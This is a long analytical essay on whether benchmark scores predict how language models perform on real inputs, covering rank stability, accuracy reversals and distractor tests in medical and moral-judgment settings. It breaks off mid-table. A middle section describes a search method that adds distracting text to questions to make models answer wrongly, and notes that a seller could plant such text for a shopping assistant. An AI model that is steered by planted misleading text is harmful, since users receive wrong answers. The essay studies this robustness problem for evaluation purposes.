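Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + an error of order 1/√d.

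The error is small because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the relation can break down. This gives some theoretical reason to expect regular losses from ordinary background, which nobody picks to cause errors, and irregular losses from attacks. However, the theorem covers data much simpler than real text, and the line it predicts has almost no constant term, so it does not explain the −0.58 on the Amazon reviews.

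### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the most careful case for this view in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that models exploit quirks of the data and that results fail to transfer to the real world. But he argues that rankings of models replicate from one dataset to another even though their accuracies do not. He calls rankings, rather than evaluations of single models, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

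His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset built to differ from ImageNet as much as possible while keeping the same size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This supports using benchmarks to compare designs. It gives weaker support for using them to choose between finished models, because buyers will not retrain the model they choose from scratch on their own inputs.

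Hardt's position is compatible with the probit line, because accuracies can fail to replicate and still be predictable, provided somebody fits a new a and b for each kind of input. But he does not claim that the old stability carries over to language models. Developers train these models on huge web collections, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leading ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

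### Rankings of language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give a mixed picture. They mostly use Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs keep their order.

The paraphrase experiment in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* fits the view well. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 models scored lower on reworded questions, five scored about the same and one improved. Yet the rank correlation τ between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, which is about chance, to 87%, and models that far apart rarely change rank order.

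Models with close scores change places much more easily. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects a subset of a benchmark's questions using a statistic that flags questions on which one family of models does unexpectedly well or badly. With half of MMLU-Pro's questions kept, τ for the whole ranking was 0.92. But among pairs of models from different developers that had been within one point of each other, 47% swapped places, close to the 50% expected by chance. A matched random choice of questions caused far fewer swaps, so not every change to a benchmark scrambles close rankings. Still, a high τ gives a buyer little assurance about which of two leading models is better.

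Changing the task as well has a larger effect. In a post about his own research, Zhang (2026) reports an average τ of 0.52 between pairs of benchmarks, across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. This means that two benchmarks rank about 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders. The underlying paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), proposes giving every model the same training on a benchmark's task before testing it. Within a model family, this changed strong disagreement between rankings into near-perfect agreement, which supports Hardt's suspicion that unequal preparation distorts the usual rankings. A company that uses a model as supplied still faces the unequal preparation, and Zhang and his colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging performance in deployment.

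Unlike these tests, *GSM-Symbolic* adds background to otherwise unchanged questions, so its results can be read as a small test of whether model rankings hold. The top three models on the template problems were GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, in that order, and adding an irrelevant clause reversed their order. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma2-27b-it and Phi-3-mini stayed below them in the same order. Twelve of the 15 pairs of models therefore kept their order, for a τ of 0.6.

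The clean scores correctly separated the strong models from the weak ones, but the top three were only 2.2 points apart, too close to rank reliably. Adding the irrelevant clause put GPT-4o and o1-preview 14 points apart, a gap that a buyer could not have predicted from the clean scores. These models date from 2024 and the clauses were deliberately difficult, so clean scores may predict the ranking better for newer models given everyday background context.

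### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller, Taori and colleagues also reported exceptions. On the tumour slides from *WILDS*, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one, so the clean score was useless for choosing among them. The correlation between clean and noisy accuracy also depended on the type of noise added to the pictures, with an R² of 0.44 for ordinary random noise and 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures. Models pretrained on other data sometimes followed a different linear trend, which is a reason for caution with language models, since nearly all of them are trained on broad collections of data before they are tested on a particular task.

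The relation can also run backwards, so that a higher clean score goes with a lower score in use. This can happen when a model relies on a spurious cue, such as the litigation codes in RVL-CDIP. Suppose a company sorts customer messages into complaints and praise, in equal numbers. In its benchmark, complaints usually contain an order number and praise usually does not, so the order number alone gives the right label 90% of the time. In deployment, a new web form adds an order number to every message, and the cue is right only 50% of the time. A model that reads the message is right 80% of the time in both settings. If a model uses the cue on a share s of messages and reads the rest, then

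clean accuracy = 80% + 10s points, and deployed accuracy = 80% − 30s points.

At s = 0.5, the model scores 85% on the benchmark and 65% in deployment. As it relies more on the order number, its benchmark score rises and its deployed accuracy falls.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found reversals of this kind in practice. They repeatedly retrained the last layer of each of ten neural networks that had been trained on the tumour slides, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better at familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

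Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this reversal because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared. Their result matters most to a developer who saves many versions of a model during training and releases the one with the best clean score. A buyer comparing finished models from different companies has less reason to expect a reversal, since the versions of each network differed only slightly in clean accuracy.

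Language tasks have similar exceptions. Teney and colleagues point to published results on three natural language inference benchmarks, where models with higher ordinary scores did worse on test sets built to defeat shortcuts. Question-answering results from the same researchers, with milder shifts, showed the usual positive relation. Teney and colleagues also cite copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed and had similar ordinary scores, but varied widely on a test of such shortcuts.

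Later work suggests that a reversal can occur without a misleading cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the data can be enough when the inputs also contain nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label. A model can fit a wrong label only by using something other than the real evidence, and what it learns can then cause errors on new inputs. Background text can contain many nuisance features, and large benchmarks often contain some wrong labels. It is unknown how often this combination reverses the ranking of language models.

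### Choosing a model and knowing its error rate

Even a perfectly stable ranking only helps a buyer choose between models. A deployer also needs to know how often the chosen model will be wrong, to decide how many people should check its output or whether to use it at all. If a company handles 10,000 messages a day, a model with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors a day. With the shift in the worked example, it makes about 1,260. Even if every competing model did worse, the company would need more than twice as many corrections as it had planned for.

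The correction also depends on the kind of input. The BERT-Large model scored 92.7 on SQuAD, about 91 on both the new Wikipedia passages and the New York Times articles, and about 81 on both Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Miller, Krauth and colleagues found that answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little of the difference between sources. A company therefore cannot work out its own a and b by looking at how its messages differ from the benchmark.

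A company can estimate the line relating published scores to performance on its own messages by labelling a sample of those messages and testing several models on it. The company can also measure its chosen model directly on the sample, so it doesn't need the line for that model. The line saves work later, when a developer releases a new model and the company wants a rough forecast from the published score. Such a forecast would have overestimated XLNet's score on the Amazon reviews by about four points.

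## The view that added-context tests exaggerate the problem

Supporters of the third view argue that the measured drops in accuracy are misleading because some altered items no longer have the same correct answer, experimenters often keep the added text that does the most damage, and that text may look nothing like what users send. Any of these would make the drop in an experiment larger than the one users experience.

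### When a stated detail seems to matter

People usually mention a detail because they think it matters, and listeners count on this. The philosopher Paul Grice made relevance a rule of cooperative conversation, the maxim of relation, which the handout *Grice's System* gives as "Be relevant." Another of his maxims is that speakers should not give more information than the exchange requires. Sperber and Wilson later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), that a listener may presume an utterance is worth the effort of processing it.

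A shopping problem that mentions last year's lower prices breaks both maxims if those prices don't affect the bill. A reader who expects the author to be cooperative will look for a use for the 10% difference, and the obvious one is to take it off the total. On this view, o1-preview's mistake on the NoOp item was in interpreting what the author meant, and its arithmetic was correct.

Irrelevant details also sway people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger told participants that someone called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also read irrelevant facts about David made less extreme predictions. Tetlock and Boettger thought people assumed the extra facts were there for a reason. A follow-up study tested this by telling one group that the facts had been picked at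 random.

The assumption that added context is relevant is usually a good one. According to *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), when people give more information than a question asks for, they choose what to add based on its relevance to the questioner.

But the assumption needs a speaker who chose the detail. Nobody chose each line of an execution log or each passage that a search engine returned, so a model has much less reason to look for a use for them. There is also some evidence from arithmetic that the assumption explains only part of the loss. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information that Shi and colleagues tried works much like telling participants that the facts are random, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. (The model may of course have paid little attention to the instruction.)

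### Asking people to relabel the altered items

The most direct way to test whether added context changes the correct answers is to relabel the altered questions. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for multiple-choice questions to which a program had added distracting sentences. Students compared 800 pairs of original and altered questions and judged whether the correct answer was still the same. They said it was for 91% of the commonsense questions and for 94% to 99% of the questions from three other benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy on the commonsense questions fell from 89.0% to 27.7%, so changed answers could account for only a small part of the drop.

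Added text can be more than background even when it leaves the correct answer unchanged. One question is about how drinking coffee affects growth, and the correct option is that it doesn't. The altered version opens with a claim that too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density, "potentially impacting overall growth". Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini chose the option that coffee prevents you from growing taller, and cited the information provided. The added text gave the model evidence for a wrong answer, so in the five-way scheme it is closer to counterfactual text than to irrelevant text.

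The students also saw both versions side by side, which made it easy to spot what had been added. A stricter test would give the clean and altered items to separate groups and compare their answers. Jia and Liang's human baseline is closer to this design, and people's scores fell far less than the models' did.

### Conversation and toxicity labels

Surrounding text sometimes changes the label. "Great argument!" is hard to judge without knowing that it replies to "you're inherently stupid". To see how often this happens, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title.

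The label differed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the conversation, and four only by the group that didn't. The percentage is low because most of the comments were plainly harmless. The two groups agreed on only seven of the 20 comments that at least one of them labelled toxic. Some of those differences are probably ordinary disagreement between annotators, since only three people in each group judged each comment.

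A larger study by several of the same researchers found a similar rate. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, collected new labels, with context, for 10,000 online comments that other annotators had already judged without it. The toxic or non-toxic label changed for 5.3% of them. The share of annotators who found a comment toxic changed for 33.9%, and it fell about two and a half times as often as it rose. The 33.9% figure somewhat overstates the effect of context, because the original labels came from ten annotators per comment and the new ones from five, so a score such as one in ten had to change.

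In both studies, then, the previous comment changed the label about one time in twenty, and in those cases it belongs to the task content. A classifier that changes its verdict on such a comment may be right to do so. But that excuses only a limited number of flips. If f is the share of items whose output flips and c is the share whose label changes when people relabel them, then

flips without a change of label ≥ f − c.

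Suppose that showing a classifier the previous comment flips 12% of its verdicts, and that people shown the same comment change 5% of the labels. Even if every label change coincides with a flipped verdict, at least 7% of the verdicts changed when the correct answer did not. Disagreement between annotators tends to inflate the measured rate of label changes, which makes 7% a conservative lower bound.

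### Moral judgment

Context matters still more when the task is to judge people's behaviour. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 101 participants judge 300 scenarios built around six kinds of action, such as stealing or killing to protect someone. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of responses supported the farmer and 18% blamed him. The researchers' program used "late at night" as one of the features for predicting how people would judge the case, although the time of day could serve as a distractor in an arithmetic problem.

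Two studies from March 2026 found that language models' judgments of moral dilemmas shifted when researchers altered the details. But the studies altered very different details, and only one is relevant to background context.

The relevant study is van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A program edited the posts in ways that were meant to preserve the facts that determine blame. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or inserted a morally irrelevant sentence. Other edits retold the story from a different point of view. Four models assigned blame by choosing one of five verdicts. The last column gives the share of unedited dilemmas on which a model's verdict varied across three runs.

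| Model | Verdicts flipped by surface edits | Verdicts flipped by a new point of view | Any disagreement in three unedited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly fall within the models' own noise. Their comparison overstates that noise, because the last column counts a dilemma if any of three runs differs, while a flip compares only one new run with the majority of those three. If an unstable dilemma varies between only two verdicts, running it again unchanged would produce a flip at between one third and two thirds of the rate in the last column. (This is a calculation from their figures, not one they made.) For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3% to 2.6%, compared with the 7.3% that surface edits produced.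 Only DeepSeek's surface flips look like pure noise. The effect is still only a few percentage points, and the surface figure mixes inserted sentences with deletions and changed details.

Flips are much more common when the point of view changes, but that edit retells the whole story, so they count as effects of rewording rather than of added context. Some may also come from the instructions, which varied with the story's format.

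A third set of edits, which added a short remark about the narrator, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. One such remark, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," is a fair reason to blame someone more. Other remarks are harder to classify. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such flips may be reasonable responses to evidence.

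The other study, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), deliberately changed details that matter to people. The edits spelled out the good consequences of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering or turned a stranger into a relative. Smuggling illegal medicine for your own child, for instance, seems more forgivable than smuggling it for a stranger. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action.

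The edits also shifted people's choices in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The share choosing the rule-breaking action rose by 8.3 percentage points when the edit added consequences, 10.5 when it added suffering and 12.2 when it added kinship. A model that ignored these edits would be less like the people it is meant to advise, so a model's shifts should not count as failures to ignore background. But the models did not always shift on the same dilemmas as people. The rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini's shifts and people's was between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the kind of edit. Similar average shifts can therefore hide many mismatches on individual dilemmas, which only relabelling each item would reveal.

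The same test would be useful for Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits. Two reviewers checked 100 of their altered posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but that does not show whether people would give the same verdict on both versions.

### When a search picks the harmful text

The sentences that Huang and colleagues added to their questions, including the ones about caffeine, came from a search for text that makes models fail. They published a later version of the work as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*. The search starts from a multiple-choice question. For each wrong option, a language model writes extra text meant to make that option more tempting. The target model then answers each altered question five times. If it is wrong all five times, the search has succeeded and keeps the question. Otherwise, the question joins a queue with the priority

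priority = exp(2/r) / depth,

where r is the share of the five answers that were right and depth is the number of rounds of added text. After one round, a question that the target still gets right 80% of the time has a priority of about 12. One that it gets right 40% of the time has a priority of about 148, so the search adds more text to that one next. Two further checks discard additions that change the question's meaning or make it more than ten times as long.

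One question in Huang and colleagues' paper asks how many people died from terrorism worldwide in 2017. The search added a sentence about an earthquake with thousands of casualties and another about fewer terrorist incidents in Southeast Asia, and the model's answer changed by a factor of ten.

A search like this can make a rare failure look common. Suppose each paragraph of background has an independent chance h of making the model fail a question, and the search tries k paragraphs. The chance that at least one of them works is

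1 − (1 − h)ᵏ.

If each paragraph has a 5% chance of being harmful (h = 5%), a search through 20 paragraphs finds a harmful one for 64% of questions, but a user who sends one paragraph still faces a 5% risk. The actual search is more effective than random tries because it uses paragraphs that almost worked to guide later tries. Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out questions on which the search was likely to succeed, which raised its success rate from 59% to 82%.

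A comparison test used the same questions with additions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in a single attempt. These additions were still meant to distract, but they were not selected through a search. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Original questions | Distracting text, no search | Distracting text found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 76.0% | 18.5% |
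| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0% | 81.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 85.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 82.0% | 49.5% |
| All seven models | 84% | 77% | 32% |

The models lost about 52 points with the search and 7 without it. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the search could also add text over several rounds. But the models lost about nine points when Claude only padded the questions with explanation and repetition, which suggests that the unselected distractors were weak. In the published version, Wang and colleagues write that fixed or retrieved distractions have only a limited effect on contemporary models, which is why they built the search. The models in the table date from 2024, so newer ones might lose less in every column.

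The harmful text also affects models other than the one it was found with. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored below 50% on questions altered using Google's Gemma-2-27B. A worst-case test is therefore informative when somebody has a motive to pick the text, such as a seller whose web page a shopping assistant will read, but it greatly overstates how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

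The remedy is to draw the background text at random from a chosen source, before any model has answered, and report the average over many draws. The problem can persist under random selection, as it did in the random version of Jia and Liang's test. But Jia and Liang designed all of their sentences to imitate the question, so a random draw from them represents only that collection.

### When inserted text is unlike real messages

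Huang and colleagues introduce their work with a believable example, a customer who buries a refund request in a story about finding products through influencers. Their experiments, however, used exam-style questions with added text written to make a wrong option tempting. Real customers ramble, but they rarely try to steer the reader towards a wrong answer. The added text also made about 70% of the altered questions from one science benchmark more than five times as long as the originals.

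However, less realistic text is not always more harmful. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that irrelevant text misled models more when it was closely related to the question. People tend to add details they think are relevant, so the background in their messages is probably closer to the question than a random encyclopedia passage. A test that inserts unrelated text could therefore understate the problem, although one that inserts invented evidence for a wrong answer would exaggerate it.

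The best evidence would come from removing text instead of adding it. Researchers would collect real messages, have people mark what the answer depends on, and cut the rest. Other people would then answer both versions, to confirm that the correct answer is the same. In the earlier notation, the cost of real background is

accuracy on (t, ∅) − accuracy on (t, b),

where b is now text that a user actually sent. Suppose an insertion test shows a loss of 15 points for some model, but trimming real messages improves its accuracy by only two. The critics would then be right about that model and that kind of message. If trimming improved accuracy by 15 points, they would be wrong.

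Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's deletions come fairly close, since they started from real posts. But they removed only one sentence at a time, at most a tenth of the text, and reported the results together with those of other edits. An easier method is to add background from real messages to benchmark questions. The correct answers are then already known, although the added text will often fit the question badly. Medical questions are good for trying either method, because patients tend to include a lot of detail when they ask them.

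### A checklist for a fair test

Neither Huang and colleagues' test nor either of the moral-judgment studies meets all of these conditions.

1. Separate groups of people answer the clean and the altered items, with the same instructions as the model. Any loss in their accuracy is the allowance for changed or unclear answers.
2. The added text contains no evidence for a wrong answer, unless the experimenter has changed the label to match.
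3. The experimenter fixes the source of the text in advance and draws from it at random, without looking at any model's answers.
4. The questions are a random sample too, and not the ones that a model finds easiest to get wrong.
5. The background comes from real inputs, or the experimenter shows that it resembles them in subject, length and position.
6. The model also answers the unaltered items several times, and the experimenter counts those changes in the same way as the flips.
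7. A control version adds neutral text of the same length, to separate distraction from the effect of a longer input.
8. The results list negative and positive flips separately for each kind of added text.

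## Whether everyday background does the damage: medical questions

Medicine is useful for studying the effect of everyday background because patients don't edit their accounts down to the relevant facts, as exam writers do. Exam questions also include the history and test results, which a doctor at a first appointment has to ask for, as *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out. Abinitha Gourabathina, a graduate student at MIT, told MIT News that medical models are often trained and tested on exam questions but then used for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

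A patient's message can differ from an exam question by including irrelevant remarks, leaving out important facts or using anxious and untidy language. Only the irrelevant remarks are background. Several well-known medical studies tested the other differences, so their results are weaker evidence about background than their titles suggest.

### Jokes and relatives in exam questions

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers started from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o took a clinical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer and wrote a sentence using it without any clinical meaning. The resulting benchmark, MedDistractQA, has two versions. The "nonliteral" version uses the term in a joke, a figure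 of speech or another sense, such as a patient whose zodiac sign is Cancer. The "bystander" version attaches a medical detail to another person or a pet, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

In one altered question, a six-year-old boy has had painful and frequent urination for two days, and his urine is cloudy and red. The question is what kind of virus best explains his symptoms. In a sentence added just before it, the patient jokes that his "favorite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". The correct option describes a double-stranded DNA virus, which fits adenovirus, a known cause of bloody bladder infections in children. GPT-4o chose single-stranded DNA. Its response cited the joke as a "hint" and kept that answer even after noting that parvovirus, the virus it had proposed, doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

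Grice's maxim of relation, which holds that speakers should say only what is relevant, may explain part of this mistake. A candidate who reads a joke about DNA in an exam question has some reason to suspect a clue, while a doctor who hears the same joke from a child has almost none. Part of the drop in accuracy on MedDistractQA may come from the exam setting, and a model told that it was reading a transcript might do better.

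Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Group | Models | Loss, nonliteral | Loss, bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models with public weights | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Medical models with public weights | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary models | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Individual losses ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 points. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose less. Clean accuracy accounted for 58% of the variation in losses on the nonliteral version and 49% on the bystander version. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both reasoning models from early 2025, were among the most robust.

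Medical training made no consistent difference. Of two medical models built on Llama-3-8B, Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than the original model, while UltraMedical lost slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect either, although a similar instruction recovered part of the lost accuracy on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

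Vishwanath and colleagues also tested retrieval by adding the closest-matching paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Evidently, even a textbook passage on the right subject can distract a model. But they added the passages to the original questions, not to the versions with distractors, so the experiment doesn't show whether retrieval would help a model recover from a distractor.

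They concluded that language models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because no clinicians answered the altered questions. Doctors would probably ignore a remark about a fish, but they might also lose a point or two when sitting an exam, and a fair comparison would have to measure that loss.

### Checking the labels and repeating the test

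Vishwanath and colleagues don't report having clinicians check that the correct answers stayed the same. The closest thing to such a check is in *EXCISE*, where Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built a harder set of questions with the same two kinds of added sentence. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology at a medical school, whom the paper does not describe as clinicians, each judged 100 of the new questions. Neither found any where the added sentence changed the correct answer. Finding no changed answers among 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so changed answers could explain only a small part of the accuracy loss on the harder set.

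The bystander sentences are irrelevant partly because they are far-fetched. Patients do talk about other people's illnesses, but mostly those of close relatives, and a mother's diabetes is family history that a doctor may need. If the test were more natural, its labels would need more checking by people with clinical training.

Hong and colleagues also tested nine newer or smaller open models on the original MedDistractQA. The scores in the table are percentages, averaged over the nonliteral and bystander versions.

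| Model | Original questions | MedDistractQA | Sentences selected to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 74.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0 | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.4 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
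| Granite-3.3-8B | 51.5 | 39.4 | 29.1 |

All nine models lost between 7 and 13 points on MedDistractQA, so the effect Vishwanath and colleagues found also occurs in later models, although none of the nine is a frontier model. Qwen3-8B lost 13.1 points when it answered immediately and 7.5 when it reasoned first.

The table also gives some support to using clean scores as a guide. Of the 36 pairs of rows, 35 keep their order on MedDistractQA, which makes τ about 0.94. In the one exception, Llama-3.1-8B overtakes Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, after starting within two points of it. A hospital that chose among these models by clean score would have chosen well but underestimated the errors. For Phi-4, the share of wrong answers rises from 29% to 37%.

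The last column shows what happens when experimenters pick the most harmful text. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong option and then answered the question with each sentence in place. Hong and colleagues scored each candidate sentence c by

log p(wrong option | c) − log p(right option | c),

using the wrong option that scored highest, and kept the sentence with the largest value. The losses rose to between 19 and 32 points for each kind of sentence. In a separate comparison on two models, picking the most vulnerable wrong option and then the most effective wording each cost a further 3.5 to 6.1 points. Selection therefore accounts for about 7 to 12 of the 21 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost, and of the 30 that Qwen3-8B lost with reasoning off.

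The harm also depends on where the selected sentence appears. Hong and colleagues put it right before the question, and accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher when they moved it to the middle or the beginning of the case. The joke in the boy's case also comes right before the question. Patients can mention a relative at any point, so a test that always uses the last position will tend to overstate the average harm.

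The questions that flipped were often ones the model had answered correctly by a narrow margin. For the selected sentences, Hong and colleagues took questions that two models had answered correctly and sorted them by how far each model had scored the right option above the targeted wrong one. In the quarter with the narrowest margins, 57% to 78% of answers changed to the targeted wrong option, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the widest margins. Clean accuracy counts all correct answers equally, whatever the margin, which is one reason it predicts these losses imperfectly.

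Each of these sentences uses a term from a wrong answer, which ordinary remarks would do only by accident. The proprietary models lost nearly 4 points when every question contained one of these targeted but unselected distractors. For those models, that is probably closer to the upper limit of the loss from an irrelevant remark than to the typical loss.

### Tone, gender and formatting

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written without changing the medical facts. They used 61 messages from synthetic cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases whose condition depends on the patient's sex. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages to swap or remove gender, to sound uncertain, or to use what the paper calls colourful language. Simple programs made the formatting changes. A message that began "I've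 developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colourful one.

Four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B then extracted whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or use a clinical resource. Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often this advice changed when a message was altered, then subtracted how often it changed when they reran the original. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home. The last column counts patients whom a model told to manage at home only after the message was altered, although a clinician's answer called for more care.

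| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

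Hardly any of this is background b, as distinct from t. Colourful language lengthened the average Reddit post by about 10% and uncertain language by 4%, mostly with interjections and hedges. The other changes altered t itself. The results are therefore evidence that the form of a message affects medical advice, but they don't show what an irrelevant story would do.

Most of the edits changed the advice on whether to see a clinician more often for female patients than for male patients, and more often led a model to wrongly drop the recommendation for women. With extra spaces, errors were about 7 percentage points more common for women. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

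Gourabathina and colleagues report that some edits to these messages raised the rate of wrongly recommending less care by more than 5 points, yet overall accuracy did not change. The opposite error, recommending too much care, must have become rarer. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed that the system was telling more sick people to stay at home.

They also had GPT-4 act as the patient in simulated conversations built from 1,333 exam-style cases. Here accuracy did fall, by 5 to 9 points for every edit in every conversational setting. The losses were similar for edits as different as typos and a swapped gender, which suggests either that almost any change lowers these models' accuracy or that the altered runs shared a procedural flaw.

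Clinicians supplied reference answers only for the original messages, and only for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. They did not say whether the edited messages called for the same care. Capital letters can hardly change what care a patient needs, but hedging might, because a patient who is unsure about a symptom gives slightly weaker evidence of it. Changing the patient's sex might too, because sex affects the probability of many illnesses that both men and women get. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) addresses this problem better by comparing the treatment choices of models and clinicians when gender, style and format are changed.

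The most natural background in the study was already in the Reddit posts. In one, a 21-year-old woman describes losing consciousness and convulsing, and asks whether this could be connected with a later migraine. She says that she was putting in an earring when it began, her boyfriend caught her, her family treats her as if she fakes illnesses, and she is still on her parents' insurance. The insurance has no bearing on the diagnosis. The earring could be relevant, though it sounds just as incidental, because a small pain can bring on a faint and a nurse practitioner had told her that she only fainted. Cutting this post down to its task content would therefore take medical knowledge. Gourabathina and colleagues kept such details in both versions of each post, so their comparison does not measure the details' effect on performance.

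### Patients' wording and newer models

In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Their cases were in the first person but gave exact symptom durations and often laboratory values, and the model had to answer with a letter from A to D. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 reference cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might say it, without adding or removing any facts.

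This study has the best label check of any described here. A physician who had seen none of the models' answers compared all 60 rewrites with the originals and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content, in some cases by softening a warning sign. The researchers replaced those eight before the main comparison. Even careful rewriting altered 13% of the cases, so in studies without such a check, some of the changed advice could be a correct response to a changed message.

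The scores below are the percentages of answers within the range of urgency that the original researchers accepted.

| | Model gives a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8 | 80.6 |
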